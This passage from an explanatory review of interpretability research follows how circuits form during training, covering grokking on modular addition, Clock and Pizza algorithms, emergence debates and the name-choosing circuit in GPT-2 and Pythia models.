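Gibson and colleagues tested this by randomly redrawing the second-to-last state of each sequence, which removes the bias on *δ* while leaving the longer-range statistics intact. As predicted, *β* still grew in proportion to time, but *δ* now grew with the square of time because its growth depended on *β*. This is much stronger evidence than a good fit to one loss curve. The predicted effect of sequence length also held in a transformer that lacked its first MLP and was trained only on the last prediction in each sequence. It did not extend to more sophisticated optimizers and position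 encodings.

### Two limits on memorising

Two thresholds determined whether the models memorised. Below the lower one, at about 94 chains, models went straight from using single-state frequencies to memorising, while above it they formed an induction head first. Near 94 chains, some random seeds produced an induction head early and others produced none within 50,000 steps.

This threshold depends on how quickly the network learns each method. The number of chains hardly affects how long an induction head takes to learn, but memorising takes longer with more chains. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the previous-state step, without changing what the network could compute, the threshold roughly doubled. It rose tenfold when they sped up memorising by giving the second MLP the identity of the chain that had produced the sequence.

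Even above 94 chains, models that had formed an induction head eventually switched to memorising, but they took longer to do so as the number of chains increased. Gibson and colleagues estimated from this trend that the time to switch becomes infinite at about 7,000 chains. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains that models memorised, gave about 5,000. Both are extrapolations, since no experiment can show that a model would never memorise.

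Limited capacity probably causes this upper threshold. In a simplified version of the task recognition head, the threshold depended mainly on the size of the task vector and the depth of the MLP that reads it. Removing one hidden layer from that MLP lowered the threshold tenfold. This makes it more plausible that limited capacity also explains why the regression models never stopped using ridge regression, though nobody has identified the corresponding bottleneck in those models.

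### Predicting the method without the circuit

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, use the trade-off between loss and complexity to explain in general what models learn on such tasks. They treat a model's output as a mixture of a memorising predictor and a generalising one. Each predictor's share of the mixture changes during training according to its loss and complexity. For example, if the memorising predictor has a 75% share and gives the next state a probability of 0.9, while the generalising one gives it 0.5, the model should give that state a probability of 0.8. Neither predictor has to correspond to a known circuit.

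For artificial tasks, this approach is a promising way to predict what a model will do. It could explain why similar transitions occur in regression and Markov chains even though the circuits differ. But researchers must already know which predictors are competing. They can derive these mathematically for regression, but for language, as Raventós and colleagues point out, they can't meaningfully count the training tasks.

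Learning speed also complicates the explanation based on a trade-off between loss and complexity. Gibson and colleagues moved the lower threshold by slowing one step of learning, which changed neither the loss nor the complexity of the available solutions. However, with fewer than about 7,000 chains, models on both sides of that threshold should end up memorising if they train for long enough. The trade-off may therefore still predict which method a model uses after very long training, while learning speeds determine which method it is using when its developer stops training.

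Knowing which method a model will learn is also not enough to predict its circuit. Gibson and colleagues trained the simplified task recognition head on a very large number of chains, with a task vector big enough to hold all the pair statistics. Its predictions on new chains were close to the best possible and nearly the same as those of a statistical induction head, even though it had no attention head that could look for matches.

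## Modular addition: slow internal change behind a sudden jump

In the label, regression and Markov-chain tasks, many models first learned a general method and later replaced it with memorised answers. Small networks trained on arithmetic can instead memorise the sums in their training data first, do badly on all other sums for a long time, and then learn to answer those too. Researchers have worked out in unusual detail what one of these networks computes, and used this to find out what had been happening inside it before its answers to the other sums improved.

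### Grokking

Modular addition wraps around to zero at a fixed number, called the modulus, much as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6, and 5 + 4 gives 2 because 9 is 2 more than 7. A modulus of *P* allows *P*² different addition problems, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on the rest. The network receives each number as an unrelated symbol, so nothing in its input indicates that 5 comes after 4.

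Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on modular addition, division and similar operations. In one run on division modulo 97, they trained the network on half of all possible problems. It solved nearly all of these within 1,000 steps, but it barely improved on the others until about step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to solve nearly all of them. They called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

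The delay was longest when the network had barely enough data to generalise. For one operation, when the network had about 25–30% of the table, reducing the training data by 1% lengthened the median delay by 40–50%. With plenty of data, accuracy on training and test problems tended to rise together. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, more than halved the amount of data a network needed, compared with most other changes to training. Power and colleagues saw that the internal vectors for the numbers formed a circle in some networks trained on addition, but they didn't work out how the networks used the circle.

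### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) fully worked out how a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons does modular addition. The modulus was 113, and they trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. Each training step used all of the training sums, so one step was one epoch, or full pass through the data. The network generalised after around 10,000 epochs.

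The finished network treats numbers as angles. For a frequency *k*, each increase of 1 is a rotation by *w* = 2π*k*/*P*, so after *P* increases the angle is back where it started. The network adds *a* and *b* in three steps:

1. Its input weights convert the numbers into cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply and combine these to get the cosine and sine of the total angle. For the cosine, the rule is cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
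3. The output weights give every possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)). This reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer.

Take 5 + 4 with a modulus of 7. At frequency 1, each increase of 1 is a rotation of 51.4°, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Their cosines are −0.22 and −0.90, and their sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The rule in step 2 gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, which is indeed the cosine of nine rotations. Step 3 then produces these scores:

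| Answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The correct answer, 2, scores highest at either frequency alone, but using both increases its lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Using several frequencies matters more when the modulus is larger. Nanda and colleagues' network used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14 alone, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct one. At frequency 35, that wrong answer scores −0.990.

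A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the key frequencies from the scores, the loss rose significantly. Keeping the key frequencies and removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%, so the parts of the scores outside the circuit were slightly harmful. This explanation is much more complete than researchers usually achieve for a circuit in a language model, and it required only the finished weights.

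### Two measures of the circuit's progress

Nanda and colleagues turned these ablations into two progress measures, which they applied throughout training:

- **Restricted loss** is the network's loss when its scores keep only the key frequencies. It is low if the rotation circuit can answer by itself.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training sums when the scores keep everything except the key frequencies. It is low if the network can answer from memory, and it rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit instead.

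Together with the ordinary losses, these measures divided training into three periods:

| Period | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | Stays low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

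The circuit was developing for 8,000 epochs while the training and test losses hardly moved. During that time, the network was gradually replacing one correct method of answering the training sums with another.

### Why the visible jump comes last

During circuit formation, the network has both a partly built rotation circuit and memorised answers. On a training sum, both raise the correct answer's score. On a new sum, the memorised part only adds misleading scores. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes these scores as noise that holds back the general algorithm until it is equally strong.

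Suppose that on a new sum the circuit gives the correct answer a score of 6 and each of the other 112 answers a score of 0, but the memorised part adds 8 to one wrong answer. The network then gives the correct answer a probability of 12%. If clean-up reduces the misleading score from 8 to 4, the probability rises to 71%, although the circuit hasn't changed.

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the noise themselves. When they kept only the key frequencies, the network could answer new sums at earlier checkpoints than the unmodified network could. But noise removal is only part of the explanation, because the restricted loss kept falling during clean-up, so the circuit was still improving.

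Weight decay explains why the network loses memorised answers that are still correct. Once the rotation circuit can handle the training sums, those answers hardly reduce the loss any further, but weight decay still penalises the weights that store them. In Nanda and colleagues' main setup, networks without weight decay or a substitute for it never generalised. Their excluded loss didn't rise either, which suggests that the circuit never formed and that weight decay also matters before clean-up. Power and colleagues' million-step division run did generalise without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues suspect that occasional instabilities in training have a similar effect in such cases.

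The amount of training data also mattered. Networks trained on 60% or more of the sums generalised immediately, but those trained on 10% or 20% had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. This is plausibly because, as in the regression tasks, memorising becomes more complex as the number of examples grows, while the general method doesn't.

During this delay, a useful circuit already exists but something else hides its effect, whereas in the plateau before an induction head forms, the parts of the circuit are still too weak to reinforce each other. The two kinds of delay can occur separately. Nanda and colleagues trained another small transformer to continue repeated sequences, using new random data at every step so that memorising was useless. Its training and test losses fell together, without grokking, but they still fell abruptly as induction heads formed.

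### What the measures required

Both progress measures use the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues found by analyzing the finished network. Someone with every checkpoint but no knowledge of the final circuit would have seen two flat losses for 8,000 epochs. The only obvious sign of change would have been a steady fall in the total size of the weights, which doesn't show what the network was learning.

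The measures also have to be adjusted for each network. Four more networks with different random seeds learned to add by rotation, but one used frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Nanda and colleagues suggest a more general version, which calculates the excluded loss for each of the 56 distinct frequencies and takes the highest. Researchers then don't need to know the final frequencies, but they still need to know that the network uses frequencies. Even that may not be enough for a different operation. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that progress on addition could be tracked by how few frequencies dominated the weights, while for multiplication a better indicator was whether the weights favoured sines or cosines.

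The training history showed that the circuit and the memorised answers had coexisted for thousands of epochs. The final weights didn't show this, because clean-up had removed most of what was memorised. The network's behaviour during training would also have been misleading. At epoch 9,000, its poor answers to new sums would have suggested that it had only memorised, even though most of the slow work of building the circuit was over.

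However, the measures did not make the jump predictable. All five networks finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but the later periods ended at different times. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when a network will generalise. They could explain the jump afterwards, but this falls short of the kind of prediction Biderman and colleagues want from a theory of training.

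### Clocks and pizzas

Nanda and colleagues found some version of the rotation algorithm in every network that had weight decay and generalised, including those with two layers, other moduli or more training data. This seemed to be good evidence that it was the standard solution, but *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that changing the attention mechanism could produce a different algorithm.

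They call the rotation algorithm the Clock. It has to multiply information about *a* by information about *b*, which attention can do because it multiplies attention shares by the values it moves. Zhong and colleagues replaced the attention shares with constants, which prevented this. The network still placed the numbers on circles, but then simply averaged the vectors for *a* and *b*, which gives a point inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm because the lines divide the circle into slices. It scores each answer as

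|cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first factor shrinks all the scores when *a* and *b* are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where the lines meet. With a modulus of 7, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 give 2. At frequency 1, the first factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, so the gap between the correct answer's score and the next-highest scores falls from 0.34 to 0.08. The network uses several frequencies, which compensates for this because two numbers that are nearly opposite at one frequency may be close together at another.

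When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores. The Clock formula, which is wrong for this network, still explained about 75%, so a formula can fit moderately well even when it describes the wrong algorithm.

The constant-attention network also had three extra circles, which worked well for the nearly opposite pairs that its main circles handled badly. But the main circles reached 99.7% accuracy on their own. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the extra circles formed early in training to make up for the main ones, and that weight decay later reduced their role. If so, they would resemble the vestigial structures that Saphra expects to find. The conjecture is based on a finished network, and researchers could test it by examining checkpoints from training.

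To see what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained many networks that mixed constant and ordinary attention. Below a certain share of ordinary attention, the networks mostly learned the Pizza, and above it they mostly learned the Clock. This threshold was higher for wider networks. Some networks probably used the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. Many used neither, since only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6–12% of the deeper ones met a strict test for circular representations. The rest arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how most of these networks add.

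So repeating an experiment with new random seeds isn't enough to show that a circuit is universal. Nanda and colleagues had varied the seeds, the modulus, the depth and the amount of data, but the deciding factor was one they had kept fixed. Zhong and colleagues discovered this by comparing finished networks, without following any through training.

The result also limits what the progress measures can show. Restricted loss keeps only the part of the scores that depends on *a* + *b*, so in a Pizza network it would replace the first factor with its average, about 0.64, for every pair. The measure would then describe a circuit that works equally well on all pairs, unlike the real one.

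How much the networks differ depends partly on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm that covers the different circuits. This may be right, but a researcher ablating a particular network would still need to know which version of the algorithm it uses. Biderman and colleagues make a related point about random seeds. Researchers who average over seeds implicitly treat the differences between them as noise.

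### Jumps created by the measure

Grokking is often discussed together with the emergent abilities of language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines these as abilities that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and that therefore can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer and coauthors attributed these jumps to the choice of measure. According to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they argued that the loss changes smoothly with model size even where accuracy jumps.

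*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that any pass mark can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump, because a rising score counts as a failure until it crosses the mark. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that if an ability counts as emergent because it is unpredictable, and a smoother measure makes it predictable, then the emergence was an illusion. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that they did not tell researchers to stop using pass-or-fail measures.

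Their evidence concerned models of different sizes, but the same problem can arise for one model during training. Grokking passes the most obvious check, because test loss also drops suddenly and has no pass/fail threshold. Still, the change can take many training steps. In Power and colleagues' division run, almost 900,000 steps separated the first clear signs of generalisation from near-perfect accuracy, which looks like a jump mainly on a logarithmic time axis. In Nanda and colleagues' network, clean-up took about a third of the first 14,000 epochs.

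As Schaeffer and colleagues might expect, grokking does have a smoother measure, restricted loss. But restricted loss tracks one circuit inside the network, while test loss tracks the network's answers, so the circuit's gradual growth doesn't make the later change in the answers an illusion.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the objection directly by examining training checkpoints on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. Performance began to improve only once the model's overall loss had fallen below a certain value, even when the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. This is good evidence of a threshold but not of a rapid change, since the loss may take a long time to pass through the values near the threshold.

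*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested whether small models that differed only in their random seeds could add longer numbers than those in their training data. Even on a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, the results fell into separate clusters. If some runs succeed and others fail, their average can change smoothly with model size even though hardly any single model is in between.

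### Jumps hidden by an average

Averaging over different kinds of text can hide sudden changes in the same way. Suppose a model learns 100 equally important skills one after another over 10,000 steps, each within 100 steps. The average loss falls by 1% of the total drop every 100 steps, and no jump is visible. Nanda and colleagues saw a small example of this when they trained a transformer to add five-digit numbers. The loss for each digit of the answer fell abruptly at a different time, but one drop was invisible in the average because it overlapped with another.

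Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that such changes are common throughout training. Even the loss on a single token may combine several skills, so they split it further, by direction in the space of all the model's weights. Between two checkpoints, the change in the loss on a token *x* that comes from movement along a direction *b* is approximately

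(slope of the loss on *x* along *b*) × (distance the weights moved along *b*)

If the slope is −0.5 and the weights moved by 0.02 along this direction, that movement reduced the loss on that token by 0.01. Kangaslahti and colleagues add a correction for curvature and choose the directions in which the average loss curves most sharply. They then group tokens whose losses changed at similar times along the same direction.

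They first tried this on a model with nine million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer but did not isolate the skill of carrying a 1. Even in the best group, only 51% of the tokens required a carry. Grouping them by direction produced a group in which 97% did. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it groups the tokens separately for each of many directions and so has more chances to produce a group with a high share of carries. But the second direction they examined already gave a group with 90% carries, so the result is probably not just luck.

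In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, many groups matched recognisable grammatical patterns. One contained places where the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Kangaslahti and colleagues did not have to choose these skills in advance, an advantage over the progress measures for modular addition. They still had to recognise the skills afterwards, partly by reading examples and labelling the groups by hand.

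Their evidence that the changes are abrupt is weaker. In the addition model, 36% of the groups had a "hidden breakthrough" after the average loss had levelled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did. But their method places a breakthrough at the point where a curve accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. So the percentage shows when the changes happened, and the evidence that they were abrupt is the shape of the plotted curves.

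A sudden change along one direction also need not mean a sudden gain in ability. In several of their examples, the actual loss on the same tokens fell smoothly, because movement in other directions contributed at other times. The model may have learned one part of carrying abruptly while its overall ability to carry improved gradually.

Schaeffer and colleagues' objection is therefore compatible with this finding, since a pass mark can make gradual improvement look like a jump, and averaging can hide many separate jumps in a smooth curve. Barez and colleagues consider it an open question which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms. Answering it for large models will require much more detailed training records. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured the addition model every 20 steps, whereas Pythia's regular checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart.

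## The circuit for choosing the right name, followed through training

Average loss can hide a drop in a specific ability as well as a sudden gain. For a short time early in training, some language models get worse at choosing between two names while their predictions of ordinary text keep improving. This task is a good test case because researchers had already worked out in detail how a fully trained model does it.

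### How GPT-2 chooses the name

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". A model could find the answer by listing the names, leaving out any name that occurs twice, and giving the one that remains. Researchers call this task indirect object identification because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small uses its 144 attention heads to choose the correct name. They mainly measured the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated one. It averaged 3.56 over sentences built from 15 templates, so the correct name was typically about 35 times as probable as the repeated one. The correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

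To find the circuit they used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one head passes to a chosen later component and leaves its other connections alone. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names. Wang and colleagues first looked for heads that directly affect the output, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on back through the model. They ended up with 26 heads in seven groups:

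| Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went", after the first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | Attend to "went" and also pass on where "John" occurred |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | The last word, "to" | Attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
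| Name movers | The last word | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | The last word | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | The last word | Copy the correct name if the name movers are missing |

The name movers copy whatever name they attend to, so the answer depends on where the S-inhibition heads direct their attention. The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its position, and the position has the larger effect.

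At the second "John", an induction head would normally raise the logit of "went", which followed the first "John". In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads instead use the induction head's output to detect that "John" is repeated and locate its first occurrence. A head can therefore pass both standard tests for an induction head and still have a different function in a particular circuit.

### How complete the circuit is

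When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as well. A high score doesn't rule out missing parts, because a model may have two separate routes to the same answer, and a circuit with only one of them could still score 100%.

"Interpretability in the Wild" reports that removing all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because eight other heads took over. It suggests that GPT-2 may have developed these backups because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. No experiment on this one finished model can settle why the heads formed, but comparing finished models trained with and without dropout might.

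In a stricter test, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared the logit differences that remained. These were similar when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But a deliberate search found sets whose removal left the two up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit seems to describe GPT-2's main mechanism for producing the answer, but not all of its backup mechanisms.

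Knowing the circuit also helped Wang and colleagues find a weakness in GPT-2. If the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", repeating "Mary" too should cause errors. Between the trip to the store and John handing over the drink, they added a short sentence about Mary's day, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 then gave the wrong name the higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% before. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, it was wrong only 0.4% of the time. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but by studying the finished model they still correctly predicted how it would behave on inputs they had not used to find the circuit.

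### The same method with different heads

Wang and colleagues studied one model at the end of its training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tested whether such findings also apply to other checkpoints and model sizes. They followed four tasks through the training of Pythia models:

- choosing between two names, as above
- choosing "he" or "she" to refer to a person named earlier
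- completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year
- choosing "are" over "is" after "The keys on the cabinet"

They measured performance in models with up to 12 billion parameters and looked for circuits in those with up to 2.8 billion. They used an automated method to score every connection by its estimated effect on the task, then kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

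For each task, models of different sizes tended to learn at similar points in training. Most formed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens and learned the year task immediately afterwards. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models learned to choose the right name. Beyond a certain size, bigger models did not learn faster. On the name task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the two largest learned about as fast as the 160-million-parameter model.

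Tigges and colleagues think that how fast the heads form may limit how fast a model can learn the task. This is plausible for heads that contribute directly to the answer, though many other structures form in Pythia at about the same time.

The individual heads kept changing after that. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. The main head for finding the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", lost this ability towards the end of training, just as another head gained it. Performance stayed steady throughout. Xu saw similar turnover among induction heads.

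To find out whether the method changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues worked out the name circuit in the finished 160-million-parameter model and reduced it to three steps. For each step, they measured how much of the relevant effect came from the expected kinds of head:

1. Induction and duplicate-token heads inform the S-inhibition heads.
2. The S-inhibition heads direct the name movers.
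3. The name movers, together with copy suppression heads, determine the output. Copy suppression heads make the model less likely to repeat a word that it would otherwise predict.

If removing everything that earlier heads pass to the name movers lowers the logit difference by 2.0, and removing only the S-inhibition heads' contribution lowers it by 1.5, the S-inhibition heads account for 75% of that step. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, these percentages were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the circuit's last step. They stayed fairly level from when the circuit formed until training ended.

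This is the strongest evidence that researchers can learn about more than one checkpoint by studying a circuit in a fully trained model. Someone who had studied only the final 160-million-parameter model could have described roughly how it chose names over most of its training. The same description would also have roughly fit much larger Pythia models.

But the result holds only for the sequence of steps. The heads that carry out each step can change, and sometimes the kinds of head change too. Only the smallest of these models had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit. In GPT-2, copy suppression works against the correct name, but in Pythia it helps by lowering the wrong name's score. The number of components in a circuit also varied during training, sometimes considerably, and the circuit for "he" and "she" changed significantly even late in training. Tigges and colleagues tracked the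 steps in this way only for the name task, and they warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of methods.

### An early preference for the wrong name

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) found that, earlier in training, Pythia models go through a period of preferring the repeated name. After 2,000 steps, or about 4.2 billion tokens, the 160-million-parameter model chose the right name out of the two only 31.7% of the time, while random guessing would score 50%. It later became almost perfect. Meanwhile, its loss on a fixed sample of text fell steadily, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000.

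At step 2,000, the model gave the repeated name a probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%. Its most likely next word was neither name in almost 99% of the prompts, so a user would hardly have noticed the mistake. The accuracy only measures which name got the higher probability, and here both were unlikely.

To find where in the prompt this preference came from, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the model's internal vector at the second "John" in a few early layers with one from a sentence that had another name there, such as "Alice". At step 2,000, this improved the average logit difference from −0.75 to +0.20. In the finished model, it lowered the logit difference from +3.79 to −0.33. A random vector of the same length had almost the same effect as the one from the "Alice" sentence, so the effect came from losing the original information.

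| Vector replaced | Change at step 2,000 | Change at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Second "John", from another sentence | +0.95 | −4.12 |
| Second "John", random | +0.92 | −4.13 |
| First "John", random | +2.15 | +2.08 |
| "Mary", random | −3.54 | −9.06 |

The reversal is not very surprising. Without the second "John", only their order distinguishes the two names, and Dahiya and Blondin balanced the order across prompts, so the average preference should be close to zero. Any change that brings the preference close to zero will help a model that prefers the wrong name and harm one that prefers the right name. The experiment does show that the second "John" is the source of both the early mistake and the later success. Replacing the first "John" instead helped at both points in training, presumably because it left the model with one fewer place to copy the wrong name from.

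### Copying before suppression

To explain the early mistake, Dahiya and Blondin looked for heads that were doing harm at that checkpoint and found 21 in the 160-million-parameter model. They replaced these heads' outputs with averages from sentences in which no name occurred twice, which improved the logit difference by 0.80. Because the averages covered many names, the replacement did not introduce a rival name. None of 200 other sets of heads with similar attention patterns and outputs came close to having the same effect.

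A further test showed that these heads copy names. Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the information that the heads read at the first "John" with information from a sentence that had a different name there. This raised the new name's logit by 2.26 and lowered the logit of "John" by 2.03.

The model seems to have learned to copy names before it learned which one to leave out, and a repeated name gives it two chances to copy. The match itself gives the name no extra boost, since two mentions raised its logit by less than the sum of their separate effects. A simple classifier could already read from the early model whether a name was repeated, but removing this information lowered the model's accuracy, so it wasn't the cause of the mistake.

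The early model lacked a working suppressing head. Dahiya and Blondin found this head by averaging out each head of the finished model in turn and choosing the one whose removal did the most damage. In the 160-million-parameter model, it was head 9 in layer 8. At the end of training, this head put 93% of its attention from the last word on the second "John" and directly lowered the logit of that name, much like the copy suppression heads that Tigges and colleagues describe. At step 2,000, it had put less than 1% of its attention there and had almost no effect on the logit. By step 3,000, the attention had risen to 85%, and the model was beginning to recover.

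Dahiya and Blondin then transplanted the finished head's weights into the same head of the early model and changed nothing else:

| Parameters | Lowest accuracy | Accuracy after transplant | Logit difference before | After transplant | End of training | Share of improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 31.7% | 68.7% | −0.75 | +0.85 | +3.79 | 35% |
| 410 million | 29.3% | 89.3% | −0.70 | +1.88 | +3.09 | 68% |
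| 1 billion | 36.3% | 81.0% | −0.54 | +0.98 | +3.23 | 41% |

For the smallest model, for example, the share is (0.85 + 0.75)/(3.79 + 0.75), or 35%. Since the rest of the early model still ran its own computations, it must already have supplied much of the information that the suppressing head needs. But the transplant does not prove that this head's growth ended the period of wrong answers in ordinary training, because many other weights changed during the same steps.

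Dahiya and Blondin also don't know why copying develops first. Suppression may only become useful once there is something to suppress, or the training text may happen to reward copying earlier. They suggest changing how copying develops during training and observing the effect on suppression. Clamping makes this kind of experiment possible in small models.

### Other runs and other models

Dahiya and Blondin also found the early preference for the wrong name in nine more runs of the 160-million-parameter model, which differed in their random seed, the order of the training text or the initial weights. Each run's lowest accuracy fell between 14.7% and 36.3%, and these lows averaged 27.7%. In all nine runs, replacing the second mention of the repeated name with another name improved the logit difference. The preference also appeared with new names, new templates, hand-written sentences and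 two-token names.

In Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, disrupting the second mention again helped early in training and hurt at the end. The same was true in OLMo 1B, although the early benefit was tiny, at 0.04. Two independently trained GPT-2 models showed a similar reversal when the researchers replaced the output of the first MLP layer. At step 1,500, the heads that would later suppress the repeated name made almost no difference in either model.

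These tests are stronger evidence that the models share an order of events than that they share a circuit. Dahiya and Blondin identified both the copying heads and the suppressing head only in the three Pythia models in the table. On a stricter measure, which also requires the correct name to gain on an unrelated third name, disabling the copying heads clearly helped the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, but the benefit was uncertain in the one with a billion.

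They also found a reversal on the year task. Replacing the vector for the last two digits of the starting year helped at step 1,000 but hurt at the end of training. The 410-million-parameter model already did slightly better than chance at step 1,000, so information can be harmful in one part of a network without pushing the model's overall performance below chance.

### How both studies can be right

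Tigges and colleagues found a stable method in many of the same models, but they started measuring only once every kind of head in the circuit was present. They thought that circuits from earlier checkpoints, where a model does the task badly, were generally not meaningful. They also counted a head only if removing it lowered the logit difference, which excludes any head that favours the wrong name. They therefore showed that the method was stable after it formed, but they could not have detected a different balance of heads before that.

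If both papers number heads in the same way, one head appears in both accounts. Head 6 in layer 4 of the 160-million-parameter model became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and was also among the 21 harmful heads at 4.2 billion (step 2,000). The two findings are compatible because the test for a name mover checks which name a head would copy if it attended to that name, not whether it attends to the right one. Copying is useful only if something else prevents the model from copying the wrong name. The 21 heads later became helpful as a group.

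The finished circuit is good evidence of how the trained model chooses a name and which heads it uses. Together with the results from Tigges and colleagues, it is also reasonable evidence of the steps the model used at earlier checkpoints, back to when the circuit formed. But the finished circuit doesn't show that the model once gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one, or that copying developed before suppression.

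Researchers also can't recreate the early model by disabling the part that developed late. When Dahiya and Blondin disabled the suppressing head in the finished 160-million-parameter model, accuracy stayed at 78%, far above the early model's 31.7%. By the end of training, other components also favoured the right name.

Dahiya and Blondin found the copying heads by testing every head at the early checkpoint for harm, whether or not it belonged to the finished circuit. Following only the finished circuit back through training would have shown that the suppressing head was nearly idle at step 2,000, but not that the copying heads were pushing the model towards the wrong name.

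### After fine-tuning

After a language model's initial training, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on conversations or other specialised data. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a circuit survives fine-tuning. The task was to remember what is in each of seven boxes. After "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and five more such statements, the model must complete "Box F contains the" with "apple".

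In Llama-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 heads that works mainly with positions. Some heads find the right box's position in the list, others pass that position on, and a last group fetches the object from there. When the researchers patched in the position from a prompt that asked about its third box, the model tended to name the third object in the current prompt.

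They then ran the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, with the average output in place of every other head:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy of the 72 heads | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with a small set of added weights | 82% | 73% | 89% |
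| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, with all weights trainable | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of 72 heads scored almost zero. Each group of heads in the circuit also did the same job in all four models, so an analysis of the original model would still have been useful after any of these changes.

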